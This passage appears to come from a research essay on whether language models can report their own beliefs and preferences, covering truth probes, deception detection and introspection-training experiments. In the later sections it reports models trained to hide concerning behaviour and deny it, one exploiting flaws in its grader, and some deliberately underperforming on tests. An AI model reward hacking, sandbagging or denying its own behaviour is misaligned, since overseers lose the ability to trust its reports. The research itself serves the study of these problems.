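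- its statement is sincere if q is above 0.5.

The avowal-gap account requires a sincere statement that p and a belief that not-p, so q would have to be above and below 0.5 at the same time. Researchers would find only honest models and liars, however many models they tested this way, and Ann would count as a liar.

The MASK benchmark has the same problem in reverse, because it treats whatever a model consistently answers as its belief.

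The circularity affects only cases where the probe and the model's statement disagree. They mostly agreed about sentience. In those cases the probe found no contrary belief, and a model without one is neither lying nor self-deceived. But when Qwen denied knowing about fraud and the classifier's output was close to 1, Kaiser and Enderby took this as a sign that the denial was untruthful. Qwen might equally have been sincere but unable to report what it knew, since the classifier's output would be the same in either case.

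To find an avowal gap, researchers need a test of sincerity whose result can differ from the truth probe's. The experiment that Kaiser and Enderby propose could in principle provide one, because it takes two separate measurements. It could be run on the Sydney model, whose probe favours Canberra. If suppressing deception makes the model say "Canberra", it was probably lying, although the steering might have removed some other block. If the probe's output changes as well, the steering has altered the belief or disrupted the probe. If the model still says "Sydney" and the probe still favours Canberra, the answer has passed a test of sincerity while the contrary representation remains, as should happen with an avowal gap.

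The result would mean something only if the features really have to do with deception, and the reasoning could again become circular in a subtler way. A liar normally says something she believes to be false, so a detector trained on examples of lying might learn to recognise a mismatch between statement and belief, which the truth probe already measures. Ann's statement has that mismatch too, but unlike a liar, she isn't trying to mislead anyone.

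So researchers would have to train or test the detector on statements that either contradict the speaker's beliefs or deceive, but not both. An actor's lines often contradict what the actor believes, but they deceive nobody. Someone can also deceive by saying only true things and leaving out the one that matters. A detector of insincerity should flag the omission but not the actor's lines, whereas a detector of mismatch between statement and belief would do the reverse. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* studies omission separately from fabrication, so suitable examples of deception by omission exist. But neither Berg and colleagues nor Kaiser and Enderby ran such a check, and there seems to be no validated test of models' sincerity that is independent of what they believe.

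In the meantime, a model's written reasoning can provide cruder evidence of insincerity. When Kaiser and Enderby forced Qwen to say "Yes", its reasoning sometimes contained an argument that AI systems have no inner experience, followed by a note that its instructions required a "Yes". In those cases, the reasoning is enough to show that the answer was insincere, without a probe. Written reasoning is less useful for establishing sincerity. If the Sydney model's reasoning never mentions Canberra, the model may be sincere, or it may be leaving Canberra out on purpose.

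Lies also usually have an audience. If the Sydney model said "Sydney" only to please a user who had already said so, it should stop when there is no user to please. Researchers could have it keep working notes that only it will read, and check which city it names there as the capital. If it writes "Sydney" while its bookings go to Canberra, the notes would be evidence that its statement is sincere and the bookings evidence of a contrary belief, and neither would depend on the probe. The test's weakness is that a model may write as if someone else were reading its notes, even when researchers tell it that no one will.

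## Reports that appear only after training

Binder's models could predict their own behavior only after training, and Ferrara fine-tuned a model to report interventions almost perfectly. If a model can report a state only after training, it may have had access to the state all along without using it, so the state was never hidden. Or the training may have given it access, in which case the state was inaccessible before and the later reports don't show otherwise.

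### Preferences that nobody put into words

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, gave models preferences that no text had described to them. They trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini to make choices on behalf of 100 characters. Macbeth, for example, always chose between two flats that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. The researchers drew five random weights between −100 and 100 for each character, and the correct choice was the option with the higher score:

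U(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅x₅

Here xᵢ is how much of attribute i the option has, on a common scale, and wᵢ is that attribute's weight. In an invented example, Macbeth gives ceiling height a weight of −100 and quiet a weight of 50. A flat with values of 0.8 for ceiling height and 0.6 for quiet scores −80 + 30 = −50. One with 0.3 and 0.2 scores −30 + 10 = −20, so he takes the second flat, which is noisier but has lower ceilings.

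The models saw 50 choices for each character but never the weights. The researchers estimated the weights each model had learned from its later choices. These correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they were weighing each attribute, and the reports correlated with the learned weights at 0.54 and 0.50. The original models' answers to the same questions correlated at 0.10 and −0.01, so general knowledge of what people want from a flat doesn't explain the result. Singh and colleagues call it the most carefully controlled positive result in this literature.

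Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. Reports also improved for new characters whose preferences the researchers had not altered, such as Jean Valjean, who was choosing a cereal. For these characters, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in the smaller model. The highest correlation anyone had found in people was about 0.80.

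The researchers don't claim that the models introspect. Training on choices might also have taught the models to describe those choices accurately without introspection, which would be the causal bypassing that *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* warns about. This can happen easily. *Me, Myself, and π* reports an experiment in which a Qwen model was trained to use randomly assigned words as the first or second word of its answers. The model could then name those words when asked what its first or second word would be, although the training never included that question. The paper's explanation is that the model learned to associate each prompt with a word, which is enough both to use the word and to name it.

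### Choices first, reports later

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, David Atkinson, Dillon Plunkett and David Bau repeated the experiment on open Qwen3 models, so that they could look inside. They trained the models with *adapters*, small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour while leaving its original weights alone. For each character there are three lists of preference weights: the intended ones (p), the ones that the model's choices reveal (p̂) and the ones it reports (p̃). Atkinson and colleagues compared them with two correlations:

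decision performance = corr(p̂, p)

faithfulness = corr(p̂, p̃)

At checkpoint 1,000, the largest model (32 billion parameters) scored 0.82 on decision performance but only about 0.25 on faithfulness. By checkpoint 3,000, it scored 0.92 and 0.83, although its training had still contained no reports.

The delay counts against the simplest kind of bypassing. If learning to choose were enough to teach the model to describe its choices, its reports should have improved along with its choices. Models with more than 0.6 billion parameters reported their preferences better than chance before this training, probably because common sense guided both their choices and their reports. The model at checkpoint 1,000 may therefore have been choosing by its new preferences while still reporting its old ones, much as people's predictions of their implicit reactions followed their explicit evaluations.

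Smaller models learned to choose about as well but did not learn to report. The reports of the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters even ended up negatively correlated with their choices, and nobody has a good explanation for this.

When Atkinson and colleagues let the 32-billion-parameter model reason in writing before it answered, its reports stayed comparatively accurate throughout training, even when its immediate reports were poor. This suggests that the model could already report its preferences at the early checkpoint if it reasoned first. They tried this on only one training run, but the result fits a simple explanation. While reasoning, the model could imagine a few pairs of flats, write down which it would choose, and infer the weights. Its report would then be a self-attribution based on evidence, like Ann's after a year of therapy.

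### Where the preference sits

To find out what differed between the checkpoints, Atkinson and colleagues removed the adapter's layers in order, starting from either end, and noted when the model's choices and reports changed. In the later checkpoint, the change came five or six layers earlier. They suggest that the model already has a mechanism for putting information into words, and that its reports become accurate once it stores the preference early enough for this mechanism to use it.

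The order matters because information can only move upwards through the layers. If the preference first affects the activations at layer 49, nothing at layer 38 can depend on it, even for later tokens. It can reach the lower layers only through text the model writes, which is fed back in at the first layer.

Atkinson and colleagues tested the suggestion by choosing which layers to train. When they trained all the layers of a 40-layer model with 14 billion parameters, it couldn't report its preferences accurately. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20, it still chose well, and its reports were much more accurate. When they trained only the later layers, the faithfulness of its reports was around zero or negative, so training fewer weights doesn't by itself explain the improvement. This is better evidence than the comparison of checkpoints, which differ in more than where they store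 the preference.

They also checked whether choosing and reporting rely on the same parts of the model. They built 32 pairs of models, each pair trained on the choices of one new character. One member of the pair started from the early checkpoint and the other from the late one. All 64 chose well, but faithfulness was below 0.3 in the first group and above 0.9 in the second. For each model, the researchers estimated how much every part of the new adapter contributed to its choices and to its reports. This gave two long lists of numbers, a and b, which they compared by *cosine similarity*:

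similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The result is 1 if the same parts contribute in the same proportions to both tasks, and near 0 if the contributions are unrelated. It averaged 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones. In the accurate group, the contributions to both tasks peaked at layer 38 of 64. In the inaccurate group, the contributions to reporting also peaked at layer 38, but the contributions to choosing peaked at layer 49.

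Because these contributions are estimates, the researchers also ran an intervention. They ranked the parts of an adapter by their importance for one task, switched on only the top few, and measured how much of the adapter's effect on the *other* task this restored. The accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the effect. This is direct evidence of grounding, since the report and the choice depend largely on the same stored information.

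The method can distinguish groups of models but not individual models. The two groups' similarity scores overlap, and a model with a low score may still report accurately. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that such a model might be a correct confabulator, meaning that its reports are true but don't come from the state they describe. Within the early checkpoint, similarity only weakly predicted which of 100 characters' preferences the model would report well (r = 0.197).

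Five numbers in a weighted sum are also about as simple as a preference can be. When the researchers tried Google's Gemma 4, only the version with 31 billion parameters learned to report accurately. It showed no delay between choosing and reporting, but it did store its preferences in early layers, as Qwen did. It is still unknown why training moves preferences to earlier layers.

### Training the report itself

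Other researchers train models directly to report their states, then test them on states that the training did not cover. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) injected concepts by adding a vector at only the last token of the prompt. They trained seven models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on 500 concepts and tested them on 121 others. The training also included sham trials, random noise, and prompts that named the wrong concept.

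Before training, no model detected more than 8.1% of the injections. Afterwards, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model detected 85.5%, up from 0.6%. A larger Qwen model detected 95.5% and named the right concept on 71.2% of trials. None of the models gave a false positive on sham trials. The results varied a lot between models, and Llama 3 8B reached only 43.3%.

The ability extended to new concepts but not to every kind of vector. When Fonseca Rivera and Africa calculated concept vectors by other methods and scaled them to the same length, detection depended on their direction. The model detected at least 64% of those with a cosine similarity of about 0.7 or more to the training vectors, and at most 9% of those below 0.3. So it had learned to recognise a family of directions, as a probe does, rather than to notice disturbances in general.

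*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* makes a stronger claim about generalisation. After training, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters identified which of ten sentences contained an injection 60.6% of the time, up from 9.6%. On a task it was not trained on, judging which of two injections was stronger, its average accuracy rose from 30.2% to 52.2%, about what guessing would score (50%). At the best combination of layer and strength, it scored 100% on this task, up from 49.9%, which suggests some real transfer under favourable conditions.

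Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained models to report habits instead of injections. They gave each of several hundred copies of Llama 3.3 70B a habit, such as adding errors when asked to fix spelling. Then they trained a single adapter that makes any of these copies describe its own habit. They tried the adapter on 56 models from the AuditBench benchmark, each trained to behave in some concerning way and to deny it. With the adapter, 50 of the 56 described their behavior correctly at least once.

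Another model had learned dozens of tricks for exploiting flaws in the program that scored its answers. It admitted 16 of 52 with the adapter and 2 without it, but never mentioned that it was trying to get a high score. The adapter also produces many false confessions. Two models that deliberately underperformed on tests said something to that effect in 33.0% of their answers, but comparable models that didn't underperform deliberately also said it in 15.8% of theirs.

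The test most relevant to hidden belief used two models that each had a habit before the researchers trained an adapter for it. Neither model had ever reported its habit when asked, and the researchers trained the adapters only on other habits. The models then reported their original habits in 8% and 10% of answers. Those rates are low, but the adapters had learned nothing about these habits from their training examples. It is as if a therapist had taught Ann to notice other things about herself, without ever mentioning her illness, and she had then said she believed she was dying.

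### Uncovering access or creating it

If a model needs very little training to report something, that suggests the training uncovered an existing ability. Macar and colleagues trained a single list of numbers and added it to Gemma's activations in the same way on every trial. Gemma's detection of new injected concepts rose by 75 percentage points, with no increase in false positives. Because the list was always the same, it couldn't indicate which trials included an injection. Gemma must already have been able to distinguish them, and the list made it more likely to report the difference.

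Shenoy and colleagues similarly found that a fixed list of numbers applied at a single layer of a Qwen model more than doubled the rate at which models described their habits. A very small adapter at a single layer achieved 68.9% of what the full adapter did. They conclude that the adapter elicits a latent ability. The Qwen model that reported many more injections after reading a document about introspection also supports this reading, since its reports increased without any training.

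But training does sometimes seem to create new access, as when preference training first let OLMo distinguish injections from sham trials. Macar and colleagues reproduced this effect with a single pass over 5,000 pairs of better and worse answers. Pairs on any single subject produced some of the effect, and no particular subject was necessary. Shuffling which answer in each pair counted as better removed the effect. So ordinary training can create a route from internal states to reports without anyone intending it. What a model could report "before training" is therefore ambiguous, because every released assistant has already been trained extensively.

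*Steering Awareness* has evidence for both readings. After training, the later layers of Gemma 2 9B gradually turn different injected vectors towards one shared direction, which the model uses to detect that an injection has occurred. The original model transforms the vectors in a similar way, but towards a direction that doesn't trigger a report even in the trained model. Fonseca Rivera and Africa conclude that training redirected a process that already existed. The information was already moving through the network before training, but it seems not to have been connected to any answer about the model's own state.

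If training builds the connection between the state and the report, the result shows little more than a probe would. Ferrara's fine-tuned model is in effect a probe that outputs sentences. Its reports show that the information was present, but not that the model could have reported it before training or that the state was a belief.

A new connection can still carry accurate information about the model's present state. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained a model to say how its answer to a question would change without a hint. The correct answers came from a record of the model's earlier behaviour, and the training penalised changes in that behaviour, though it still changed a little. Where the model's current behaviour no longer matched the record, its explanation agreed with the current behaviour 79% of the time. When the researchers removed the penalty, the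 explanations fitted the old record better. Training can therefore produce reports that follow the model's current state instead of repeating the answers it was trained on, but it doesn't always.

Even an accurate new report may be only a self-attribution, like that of Moran's patient. Fonseca Rivera and Africa found that models trained to detect injections were worse at resisting vectors that pushed them towards wrong answers to factual questions. They gave the intended wrong answer between 4 and 25 percentage points more often than before training. This was partly because the untrained models more often wrote nonsense under strong injections, but being able to report an influence still did not give the trained models any control over it.

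Training can also change much else about a model. Gemma 2 9B's score on a test of school mathematics fell from 82.8% to 13.0%, and the larger Qwen model's compliance with harmful requests rose from 1% to 23% without any injection. If researchers trained the Sydney model this heavily and it then said "Canberra", its answer would be evidence about a rather different model from the one that said "Sydney".

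### What depth can and can't explain

Atkinson's results give "inaccessible" a mechanical meaning. A state is inaccessible to an immediate report if it enters the computation only after the layers that determine the report. A probe at a later layer would find the state, and it could affect other behaviour. Rewording the question would help the model report the state only if the new wording brought it in earlier or led the model to reason in writing. This would explain why the early checkpoint reported its preferences well when it could reason and badly when it couldn't.

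The best layer differs between models and tasks, and it isn't always an early one. Fonseca Rivera and Africa's Llama model detected 88% of injections made two thirds of the way through the network, but only 35% of those made a quarter of the way through. In Rubin and colleagues' test, by contrast, OLMo located injections at the first layer much better than those at the seventh. Shenoy and colleagues' single-layer adapters worked best around the middle. The information has to arrive where the model can use it for the particular report.

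A state that enters at too late a layer to be reported doesn't fit neatly into Stich's distinction. Nothing blocks the report the way Ann's wish to live blocks hers, but the state isn't unreportable by nature, since more training on choices alone can make it reportable. The layer at which a state enters also has nothing to do with motive, so late entry could explain why a belief is unconscious without making the model self-deceived in Audi's sense.

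It is unclear whether truth representations could be inaccessible in this way. Plunkett's models learned their preferences from choices and never saw them stated, so they had to find a way to put them into words. A model that knows Australia's capital was probably trained on "Canberra is the capital of Australia" many times, and learned to write the sentence as it learned the fact. If it can't state the fact, a block on reporting it seems more likely than a representation that forms too late to be used.

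Choosing a flat expresses a preference, much as an avowal expresses a belief, while the list of weights is a self-attribution. At checkpoint 1,000 the model therefore expressed its preferences well but described them badly. The Sydney model has a different problem because its *expression* of belief contradicts the state that the probe reads.

An experiment could make the two cases more alike. Researchers could invent a country and train a model on documents that give its capital as Arlen and on travel bookings that make sense only if the capital is Tovik. At some checkpoint, the model might answer "Arlen" when asked for the capital but book hotels in Tovik. If a representation of Tovik as the capital appeared only in the later layers, the researchers could copy those activations to an earlier layer and ask about the capital again.

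An answer of "Tovik" would suggest that the model had been able to state the belief and that the information had arrived too late. But the copied activations might just make the model likely to say the word "Tovik", so the researchers would also have to check that it didn't answer "Tovik" when asked for the country's largest port.
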